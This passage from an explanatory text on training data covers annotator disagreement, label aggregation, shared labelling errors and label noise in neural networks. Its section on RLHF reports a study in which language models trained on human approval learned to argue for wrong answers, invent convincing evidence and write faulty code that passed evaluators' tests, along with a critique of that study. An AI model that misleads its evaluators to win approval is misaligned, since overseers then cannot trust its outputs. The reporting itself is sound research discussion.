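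The test favours networks trained on normative labels, because those labels define the right answer. This makes sense for a network meant to reproduce human decisions about violations, but descriptive labels would be the natural standard for one meant to report sugar content. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers routinely use descriptive labels to train systems that make normative decisions, but they found few public records of how such labels were collected.

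### What a majority vote does

Developers often deal with disagreement by taking a majority vote. This works well when annotators share a concept and make independent slips. If each of five annotators is right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942.

The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time.

When annotators use different thresholds, a majority vote picks the middle one. Suppose five annotators start calling a plant a tree at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 metres. The majority says yes from 4 metres upwards, and would still do so if the strictest annotator's threshold were 20 metres. A network trained on all five labels keeps more information than the vote, because its output rises from 0 to 1 as the plants get taller. A developer who wants a stricter definition can raise the cut-off on that output.

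When annotators define a word in two ways, a majority vote favors the more common definition, even though neither group is making a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators define trees by height, which includes giant bamboo, and 40% define them by wood, which excludes it. A vote of five randomly chosen annotators says yes to bamboo 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 says yes about 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes the labels more consistent by removing the minority's definition, until the labels look as if every annotator defined trees by height.

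A majority vote can create a concept that no annotator holds. Suppose one annotator calls any tall plant a tree, another calls any woody plant a tree, and a third calls any plant with a single trunk a tree. The majority label is yes for plants with at least two of these features, and a network trained on the majority labels would learn that rule.

Training on all the labels avoids this loss, but an output of 0.6 is still ambiguous. It could mean that 60% of annotators are certain that bamboo is a tree and 40% are certain that it isn't, or that every annotator is unsure and says yes 60% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who gave which label.

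### What individual labels add

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) calculate how much is lost by taking a majority vote when annotators do share a concept. In their basic model, each photo's score is a weighted sum of its features. Annotators are equally likely to say yes or no at a score of zero, and the chance of a yes rises along an S-shaped curve as the score increases. Every photo receives m labels, and the learner tries to recover the weights.

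When the learner knows the shape of the curve and uses all m labels per photo, the variance of the estimated boundary between yes and no falls in proportion to 1/m. With majority votes, it falls only in proportion to 1/√m in the standard case. Going from 4 to 16 labels per photo therefore cuts the variance to about a quarter with all the labels and to about half with majority votes, if these large-sample rates already hold.

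The reason is that a large vote turns both 70% and 90% agreement into a yes, so the labels don't show how far each photo is from the boundary. Only photos very close to the boundary still have uncertain outcomes, and their share shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

Training on majority votes also makes the model overconfident about individual annotators. If 70% of annotators say yes to a photo, a majority of five says yes 84% of the time, and the model learns the higher number. Cheng and colleagues prove that the model's scores are inflated by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of voters. They also show that correcting this from the majority votes requires knowing both how many people voted and how their answers depend on the score.

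The advantage of individual labels depends on modelling the annotators correctly. If the learner assumes the wrong curve, adding annotators eventually stops improving the estimate from individual labels. The majority-vote estimate keeps improving at its slower rate, so with enough annotators it can be the better choice. Cheng and colleagues show that estimating each annotator's reliability and using it in training can restore the faster rate.

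They tested these predictions on 108 photos of two similar blue birds, each with 39 labels. Training on all labels gave lower error and better calibration than training on votes. The result was the same for 441 photos from CIFAR-10H on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. On the full set of 10,000 photos, the two methods differed little because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the photos.

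In both experiments, "error" meant contradicting the annotators' labels, not misidentifying what the photo showed. The theory also assumes that all annotators use the same weights and differ only in how reliably they apply them, so it doesn't cover disagreement between people who define trees by height and people who define them by wood.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for weighing annotators in 1979, to deal with unreliable clinical measurements. It estimates how often each annotator is wrong without being given any correct answers. For yes/no labels it works as follows:

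1. Take the majority vote on each photo as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers. This gives two error rates per annotator, one for yes cases and one for no cases. Also estimate the overall share of yes cases.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each photo is a yes, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Re-estimate the error rates from these probabilities. A photo with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

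The recalculation in step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The odds of yes for a photo are the overall odds of yes, multiplied for each annotator by

P(their label | true answer yes) / P(their label | true answer no).

Suppose yes and no are equally common, Ana is wrong 10% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each wrong 40% of the time. If Ana says yes to a photo and the other two say no, the odds that yes is correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4, which is a probability of 80%, even though the majority said no.

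Agreement rates alone can show who is more accurate, because accurate annotators agree with others more often. Ana and Ben agree 58% of the time, as do Ana and Carla, while Ben and Carla agree only 52% of the time. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If each person makes both kinds of error equally often, each of these numbers is the product of two people's values of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. Ana's value squared is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so her value is 0.8 and her error rate is 10%. The same agreement rates would also occur if everyone were usually wrong, so the calculation has to assume that annotators do better than chance.

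It also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose Ben and Carla always give the same label because they share a concept, and each is still right 60% of the time by Ana's standard. The same calculation then gives Ben and Carla an error rate of zero and raises Ana's from 10% to 42%. The Dawid–Skene method gives the same result because Ben and Carla are the majority on every item from the start. So when annotators use two meanings, the method can classify the smaller group as unreliable.

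Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators whose labels were independent by design. Networks trained on Dawid–Skene labels made fewer errors than networks trained on majority votes, and using the estimated probabilities instead of a firm yes or no reduced errors further. GLAD, a related method that also estimates how difficult each photo is, gave similar improvements. Training directly on every label did best, but in this simulation the researchers had given the learner the correct model of the annotators.

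### When a minority label is an error

The Dawid–Skene method treats every label that differs from its inferred answer as an error. Chew and colleagues (2026) compared this view with one in which each annotator may have their own correct answer. Their framework allows for lapses, personal interpretations, difficult items, and annotators' general tendencies, such as being strict.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to the sentence pairs whose four annotators had later reviewed their own labels. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they defined an error as a label that the annotator later rejected, error rates varied much more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05).

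The difference is clearest on ambiguous items, where the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher but the odds of annotators rejecting their own label were about a third lower. People who disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous sentence usually stood by their answer. The factor of nine is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items.

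Chew and colleagues also looked at whether annotators accepted one another's labels and explanations. They typically did about 90% of the time, but some were much stricter than others, and certain pairs accepted each other's answers unusually often. Those pairs may have shared an interpretation, or they may have shared a bad shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because it uses the same words. Four annotators and one task are too few to show how common either pattern is elsewhere.

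The cause of disagreement affects what developers should pay for. Chew and colleagues recommend clearer items and instructions when difficulty causes most of the disagreement. When stable differences between annotators cause it, they recommend recording who gave each label and training models that can use that information.

### A separate output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues built such a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that specialists grade on a five-point scale. They had 126,522 training images, each graded by one or more of 54 ophthalmologists and trainees. Most of the network was shared, but it had a separate output layer for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one more for all the others combined. Each doctor's output was trained only on the images that doctor had graded.

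After training, the network could estimate the grade each of the 31 doctors would give any image. Averaging these estimates was the simplest way to get a single grade. Guan and colleagues also trained a weight for each doctor. For every training image, they combined the predicted grades of the doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights so that the result better matched the grades from those who had. A doctor's weight rose if their predicted grades helped to predict their colleagues' actual grades.

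To test the models, three retina specialists graded 3,547 new images and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. The table also gives the error rate for deciding whether the disease is moderate or worse, a yes/no question that clinics often use.

| Model | Wrong grade | Wrong yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| One output, trained on labels corrected for estimated reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% |
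| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |
| One output per doctor, weights that vary with the image | 20.63% | 9.12% |

Guan and colleagues removed about one in seven of the grading errors by modelling the doctors separately and weighting them. Correcting the labels beforehand, with a method related to Dawid–Skene, hardly helped. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further gain, although the researchers had expected some doctors to be better on certain kinds of image.

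The weights still measure agreement with other doctors. The training data contained no independent diagnosis, so it could not have revealed a mistake that all the doctors made. But the separate outputs preserve differences between doctors that an average would remove, and a clinic could look at one doctor's predicted grade or the spread across all 31 doctors.

### Can a model recognise its annotators?

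A network may pick up differences between annotators even when it isn't told who they are. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this with BERT, then among the strongest pretrained language models. They used MNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

They first added the annotator's ID to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

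They then removed the codes and trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators from the text alone. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are right, and has a maximum of 1. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.91. It scored 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA annotator, who had written 24% of that dataset. On MNLI, which had 380 annotators and over 400,000 examples, it scored below 0.5.

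In a third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested models on examples from annotators who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of less productive annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was higher for some groups and lower for others.

To check whether new annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive annotators one at a time and moved 10–30% of that person's test examples into the training data. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples barely changed on MNLI but rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions in those two datasets weren't inherently too hard for the model.

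However, these annotators wrote the examples as well as labelling them. The model could recognise an annotator's phrasing and learn how it related to the right answers, for instance if the annotator tended to word correct options in a particular way. The experiments don't show that BERT learned anyone's threshold or concept.

When developers assign photos to annotators at random, a photo contains no clue to who labelled it. A network trained only on the photos and labels then can't learn each annotator's concept separately, and its best output is the blend given by the formula at the start of this section. But assignment may not be random. If each clinic's doctors grade images from their own camera, a network could learn to recognise the camera and reproduce that clinic's grading habits.

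## Errors that all annotators share

A shared error is a mistake that all annotators make on the same recognisable kind of input. Disagreement between annotators is visible in the labels, but a shared error may leave no trace in them. Suppose 5% of the photos in a dataset show convincing plastic trees, and every annotator labels these as trees and all the other photos correctly. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly will then be right about whether a photo shows a real tree on only 95% of the photos, however many labels it learned from.

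More labels still help with the other photos. If annotators also misclick at random on 10% of all photos, each annotator is right 86% of the time, counting the few plastic trees they reject by accident. A model that pools enough labels averages out the misclicks and reaches 95%, which makes it more accurate than any of its annotators. More labels can't raise its accuracy further, because the yes rate for plastic trees is 90% and extra labels only confirm that rate more precisely.

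The usual quality checks don't detect shared errors. Annotators label plastic trees "yes" as consistently as they do oaks, so the Dawid–Skene method would count those labels as correct. A majority vote also keeps any mistake that most annotators make, even if some don't make it.

### Two targets behind the same labels

The developers might want the model to learn f₁, "the photo shows a living tree", or f₂, "the photo shows something that looks like a tree". The annotators' labels are the same in either case, but they are wrong for every plastic tree if the target is f₁ and all correct if it is f₂.

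Let D be the share of photos on which f₁ and f₂ give different answers, which is 5% here, and let h be any classifier that the learner might end up with. On a photo where f₁ and f₂ differ, h can match only one of them, so its two error rates add up to at least D:

error(h, f₁) + error(h, f₂) ≥ D.

The labels look the same whichever target is right, so the learner is as likely to end up with any given h under one target as under the other. The inequality therefore holds for expected errors too. Since the two expected errors add up to at least D, at least one of them is D/2 or more, which is 2.5% with 5% plastic trees.

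This is a limit on the best possible hedge, and a learner can easily do worse. A model that follows the labels has an error rate of zero if the target is f₂ and 5% if it is f₁. A learner that ignores the labels and chooses between f₁ and f₂ by coin toss has an expected error rate of 2.5% in both cases, which meets the limit exactly.

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves this limit for labels that a language model produces by following written instructions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical framework for learning from examples. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is to label comments as toxic or safe, but it doesn't mention sarcasm. Sarcastically calling someone a "genius" is toxic if personal attacks count, but safe if only literal insults do. If the labels would be the same whichever reading the developers intended, more labels can't reveal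 which one they meant.

The theorem also covers labels that give a partial hint. For a learner with m labelled examples,

larger of the two expected errors ≥ (D/2) × (1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the learner's sample under f₁ and under f₂. It is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are the same and 1 if the learner can always tell from the sample whether the target is f₁ or f₂.

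Anahtarci assumes that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, that each label depends only on its own input and possibly the target, and that the learner's score is its error rate on that same distribution. For the full D/2, every label must have the same probability under both targets at almost every input. The labels may be noisy, and the learner may use any rule, including a random one.

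Suppose that if the target is f₁, annotators notice the plastic in one plastic tree out of ten and label that tree no, and that if the target is f₂, they label every plastic tree yes. They make no other mistakes. Under f₁, one example in 200 is a plastic tree labeled no, and a single such example shows that the target is f₁. The chance of seeing none in m examples is 0.995ᵐ, so the limit falls from 2.5% to 1.5% after 100 examples and to about 0.02% after 1,000.

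That only works if the learner can rule out other explanations for the no labels. Annotators who have f₂ in mind but misclick on one plastic tree in ten would produce the same labels. If the learner has to allow for this, it again can't distinguish the two cases, and the limit returns to 2.5% however many examples there are.

The proof doesn't depend on who or what supplies the labels, so it applies to human annotators too. Anahtarci's method for measuring ambiguity, however, counts the inputs for which a given language model assigns at least a chosen probability to more than one label. With a small Qwen model, one wording of an instruction gave a limit above zero and a paraphrase gave zero. Each measurement describes only one model with one prompt, and the paper says extending the results to human interpretations would need outside validation.

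### Aims or mistakes?

If we call an annotator's yes to a plastic tree a mistake, we assume that the annotator was trying to identify living trees. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't establish what a person was trying to do. The paper splits a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which includes all of the person's biases and blind spots and turns those wants into actions, the only part an observer sees.

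The table applies this split to the annotator. All three explanations predict the same clicks on every photo.

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator acts on it |
|---|---|
| Say yes to living trees only | Competently, except that plastic trees fool them |
| Say yes to anything that looks like a tree | Competently, with no exceptions |
| Say yes to everything except living trees | By doing the opposite, except on plastic trees |

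The third explanation is consistent with the clicks, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They do this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours useless explanations over sensible ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, but a useless one can do this with very little added to the program. For example, it can treat the person as wanting nothing and just acting this way, or as wanting to perform exactly the actions they perform and succeeding every time. A sensible account of human wants and biases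 requires a longer program.

Simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed explanation either. If an explanation has reward function R and planner p, negating R and changing p to negate its input before planning gives the same actions, and the new program is barely longer. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

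Watching the annotator for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. That would include taking back the yes after scratching the bark and finding plastic. To conclude that the first yes was a mistake, the observer still has to assume that people's better-informed judgements are a better guide to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when someone is irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

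### What can still favour the right candidate

The D/2 limit concerns the worst case for a learner whose only evidence is the labels. It doesn't say that f₁ and f₂ are equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, the odds of f₁ after seeing the labels are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(labels | target is f₁) / P(labels | target is f₂).

This ratio is 1 when the labels are equally likely under both targets, so the odds don't change. A developer who was 90% sure before labelling that the target was living trees is still 90% sure afterwards. If the developer chooses f₁, the expected error is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, well below 2.5%. This improvement comes entirely from the developer's prior belief, and the worst-case error is still 5%.

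Pretraining can have a similar effect, because a pretrained model may already represent living trees in a way that makes f₁ easier to learn than f₂. This is most likely to matter when the training set contains no plastic trees, because training on plastic trees labelled yes would push the model towards f₂.

Researchers have also tried to get correct answers from pretrained models without human labels for the difficult questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two families of these methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Easy-to-hard methods train on easy questions that have reliable labels, in the hope that the model will apply the same standard to hard ones. Unsupervised methods use no correct labels and search for a consistent way to divide statements into true and false.

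In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. Canavan and colleagues made one solution in each pair stand out, for instance by adding a character who agreed with it. They chose that solution at random, so the character's opinion was unrelated to correctness. Performance still fell for the most noticeable features. In another test, each statement was either true or false and also had a political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

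None of the methods worked reliably in these tests, and combining them helped only partly. A pretrained model may favour truth if that is the most prominent difference between the examples, but it may just as easily favour political leaning.

### Asking patients instead of radiologists

A second source of evidence avoids the limit if it gives different results under the two candidates. The knee X-ray study mentioned earlier is an example. Radiologists usually grade arthritic knees on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain either has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or comes from something in the knee that the grade doesn't record.

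More grades from more radiologists couldn't show which of these explanations was right, because the scale would still leave out the same features. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 new patients.

Before adjustment for severity, the gap in pain between Black patients and the others was 10.6 points on a standard knee questionnaire. The gap fell to 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and to 6.1 among patients with the same score from the network. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3–16%) and the network's scores for 43% (33–56%). The table gives the results for all three gaps the study examined.

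| Gap in reported pain | Share explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the network's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Less and more education | 8% | 30% |

A network trained to predict pain will naturally predict it better than a scale meant to measure bone damage. The researchers checked several other explanations for the result. The network's output has many more levels than the radiologists' five grades, so they sorted it into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, and it still explained more of the pain than the grades did. It also predicted pain better within racial groups, so it hadn't just learned to recognise a patient's race. The radiologists' grades and other standard measurements together accounted for only 73% of the variation in the network's scores.

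The network's results also depended on which patients were in the training set. The network reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grades did, on average, when its training set included Black patients, and 2.3 times as much when an equally large set excluded them. Without Black patients, the network had less opportunity to learn features that matter more often in their knees.

The study still used the radiologists' judgements. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* notes that the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for. Reported pain is an imperfect measure of damage because it also depends on the rest of a patient's life. The network's scores explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the standard grades, and the researchers couldn't say which features the network was using. But the result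 is good evidence that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grades leave out.

### Checking a random sample

Often there is no second measurement like reported pain for every input, but a more reliable procedure can check a small sample. This is called adjudication. Suppose annotators label 100,000 photos and say yes to 45% of them. A botanist visits the sites of 1,000 random photos and finds that 50 were labelled yes but show plastic trees, and that the other 950 labels are correct. The best estimate of the share of photos that show living trees is then 45% − 5% = 40%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

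The annotators' labels are still useful here. If the developers used only the botanist's 1,000 answers, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. The labels account for most of the variation between photos, so the developers need the botanist's answers only to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends this idea to a common three-level setup. An automated classifier scores every item, people label a random sample of the items, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample. The researchers choose the chance π that an item enters the sample and the chance ρ that a sampled item goes to the expert, so they know both exactly.

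Let g be a prediction of the expert's answer from the automated score, and μ a better prediction that also uses the human labels. A is the expert's actual answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. R is 1 if people labelled the item and V is 1 if the expert then adjudicated it; otherwise they are 0. Each item gets the corrected value

g + (R/π)(μ − g) + (RV/(πρ))(A − μ).

Over repeated random draws, R/π averages 1, and so does RV/(πρ). The corrected value therefore averages g + (μ − g) + (A − μ), which equals A. The predictions g and μ can be badly wrong without biasing the result, as long as the researchers fit them on other items. Better predictions only make the result more precise.

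The corrected values are right on average, but the value for a single photo isn't a usable label. Suppose 10% of photos go to annotators and 25% of those go to the expert. A plastic tree with g = 0.9 and μ = 0.95 that the expert rejects gets a value of 0.9 + 10 × 0.05 − 40 × 0.95 = −36.6. A plastic tree outside the sample keeps its wrong score of 0.9. The large negative value offsets the wrong scores of the many plastic trees that nobody checked. The method also works for logistic regression, whose equations are linear in the label.

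In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the method's typical error was 10–17% lower than that of an estimate from adjudicated labels alone, provided the annotators' labels were informative. Its confidence intervals also contained the right value about as often as they should. But the Wikipedia tests used a human reference panel's labels as the right answer, so they couldn't show whether the method corrects an error that the whole panel shares.

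Choosing which items to adjudicate is particularly important for shared errors. Many projects send an item to an expert only when two annotators disagree, so the expert would never see a plastic tree that fools every annotator. Chew and Williams allow researchers to check disagreements more often, but require that every item, including those on which annotators agree, have some chance of adjudication.

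Finding rare shared errors takes larger samples. If 5% of photos show plastic trees, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

All of this depends on the adjudication being right. Chew and Williams assume that the expert's answer equals the true label, and for subjective questions they define the true label as whatever the adjudication procedure would produce. If the botanist works from the same photos as the annotators and also mistakes the plastic trees for real ones, the formula will reproduce her mistakes and still give a narrow confidence interval. The developers need a separate reason to believe that her procedure measures what they want to know, such as knowing that she touches the bark.

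### When training seeks out human mistakes

In the examples so far, the share of misleading inputs was fixed. That changes when a language model writes answers and its training rewards those that people approve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically trains a reward model to imitate human judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. If c is the share of answers that are correct, then

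approval rate = c × P(approve | correct) + (1 − c) × P(approve | wrong).

The model can raise its approval rate by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of its answers are correct and people approve 80% of those. If people start approving 60% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, the approval rate rises from 60% to 70%, even though half of the answers are still wrong.

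*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with real evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each choice. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators in both tasks judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

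For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the students' habit of trying a few simple cases. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It also shows the share of all judgements that were wrong.

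| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

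Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, question how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. They estimated this share by asking GPT-4o. The reward models' input left out the story entirely, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

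Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

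This replication covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it doesn't show how often people would approve the improved model's remaining mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also didn't rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

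The original evaluators approved more wrong answers, so the effect was real in that set-up, but the set-up nearly met the conditions for the D/2 limit. A reward model that has never seen the story must give a true answer and a false one the same score if the arguments for them sound equally good. Training on those scores can't teach the language model which answer is true.

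## Where labelling errors end up inside a network

A network can fit a wrong label by changing its output for every photo of that kind or by treating the one photo as an exception. Networks mostly treat random errors as exceptions, which they learn late in training and, in several experiments, mainly in their last layers. Errors that follow a recognisable pattern end up elsewhere, so a repair that works for random errors may not fix them.

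### Shared patterns first, exceptions later

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photos of living oaks, and annotators labelled 10 of them "no" by mistake. Early in training, the network gives all the oaks about the same output, say 0.5. The "yes" labels then push the score up by 990 × 0.5 = 495 and the "no" labels push it down by 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the output rises for every oak, including the mislabelled ones.

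At q = 0.99 the pushes balance, as they did at 0.7 for the blurry tree. After that, the network can lower its loss only by using details that separate the ten photos from the rest, such as the exact arrangement of branches in one of them. With enough weights, it can learn to output "no" for exactly those ten photos, which researchers call memorisation.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of standard image datasets and found that networks trained on them could memorise the shuffled labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) recounts that the networks reached almost perfect accuracy on the training labels but did poorly on new images with true labels.

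*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) studied the order in which networks learn. It compared training on real data from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photos in ten categories, with training on noise. Networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised anything. Some regularisation techniques, which limit how closely a network can fit its training data, hindered memorisation but still let the network learn from real data.

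When some labels are wrong, a network's accuracy on new photos tends to peak early and then fall, even as its accuracy on the training labels keeps rising. Developers can stop training at the peak, which is called early stopping. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes a similar two-stage process in theory and in image networks trained on two CIFAR-10 categories, which is effectively a yes/no task.

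The two kinds of learning can also be separated in larger models. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a vision transformer, a widely used type of image model, trained on ImageNet with 10% label noise. The researchers added a penalty based on how well an extra output could predict random labels. As they strengthened the penalty, the model fitted fewer of the wrong labels, but its accuracy on the intact ones stayed high. The model was most accurate on new photos at a penalty strength where it fitted few of the wrong labels.

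### Why a group's errors stay in the group

The oak example assumes that the mistakes are scattered. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) tested mistakes confined to one kind of photo. They relabelled 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set as cats and trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, until it fitted every training label. The network then classified roughly 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats, and the other categories were largely unaffected.

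In a yes/no version of the experiment, the only labels were "animal" and "object", and 30% of the cats were deliberately labelled "object", which made 3% of all labels wrong. After fitting the training set perfectly, the network classified about 30% of new cats as objects and made few mistakes on other animals, even though no label had identified any animal as a cat.

One reason is that the errors on cats form a pattern that many examples share, so the network can lower its loss by recognising cats. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories are animals. If the network treated all animals alike, 5% of their labels would be wrong and the lowest possible average loss on animals would be 0.199. If it could recognise cats, it could output 0.7 for them and nearly 1 for other animals, and the average loss would fall to about 0.102.

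That explains an output of 0.7, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the network would still label every cat "animal". The 30% error rate appears because the network went on to fit the individual training cats labelled "object". Nakkiran and Bansal compare this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new photo the label of the most similar training photo. The photo most similar to a new cat is usually another cat, and 30% of the training cats are labelled "object", so about 30% of new cats get that label too. Nakkiran and Bansal prove their claim for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but for neural networks it's a conjecture supported by experiments.

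The conjecture applies to any group that the network could learn to recognise from the same number of examples if the groups were labelled. Within each such group, each answer's share on new photos should match its share of the training labels. In another test, one category was mislabelled as another at rates from 0 to 100%. The best possible rule would switch abruptly from no errors to all errors at 50%, but the network's error rate rose roughly in step with the mislabelling rate in training.

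The effect fails in two cases. A simple fully connected network can't tell cats from dogs well on CIFAR-10, so it can't confine its errors to cats. A ResNet whose training is stopped early hasn't yet learned to label 30% of the training cats as objects, so it doesn't label 30% of new cats as objects either.

In the digit experiment by Guan and colleagues, half of the training labels were wrong, yet the network misread few new digits. A network that copied its training labels in the way Nakkiran and Bansal describe would have misread about half of the new digits. Early stopping and similar limits also help to explain this difference, because a network can average out random errors only if it does not fit them all.

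Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove a similar result for yes/no labels that are wrong at random with probability e. They consider networks with very simple weights that fit every training label, choosing either the smallest such network or a random one. With enough training data, the chosen network disagrees with new noisy labels at a rate close to 2e(1 − e). The disagreement formula from the customs example gives the same rate for a rule that is wrong as often as the labels are. At e = 0.3, the network disagrees with about 42% of new labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 30%. Such a network is therefore wrong about as often as its labels, and training on many labels does not average out their errors.

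Harel and colleagues prove only a weaker upper limit for errors that depend on the input. Their theorems also don't cover ordinary gradient training, although they note that other researchers' experiments show a similar linear relation between noise and error.

### Comparing what two layers represent

A network that gives wrong answers may still represent the right distinction in an earlier layer. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* by training the same networks with and without wrong labels and comparing their representations.

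They trained networks with a single fully connected hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, and networks with four convolutional stages, which detect patterns in patches of an image, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos. They made each type in many widths, from too narrow to fit the training labels to far wider than necessary. Before training, they gave each training label a probability p of being replaced by a random one, then kept the labels fixed. The test labels stayed correct.

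To compare representations, they used a measure called information imbalance. It checks whether items that are close together in representation A are also close together in representation B. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in A, then find that neighbour's rank in B, where the closest item has rank 0. With N items,

Δ(A → B) = 2 / (N(N − 2)) × the sum of these ranks.

The measure, which needs no labels, is 0 when nearest neighbours in A are also nearest neighbours in B, and around 1 when knowing a point's neighbours in A doesn't help predict its neighbours in B.

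Take four trees in a park. Representation A is their position on a map, and representation B is only how far east they are.

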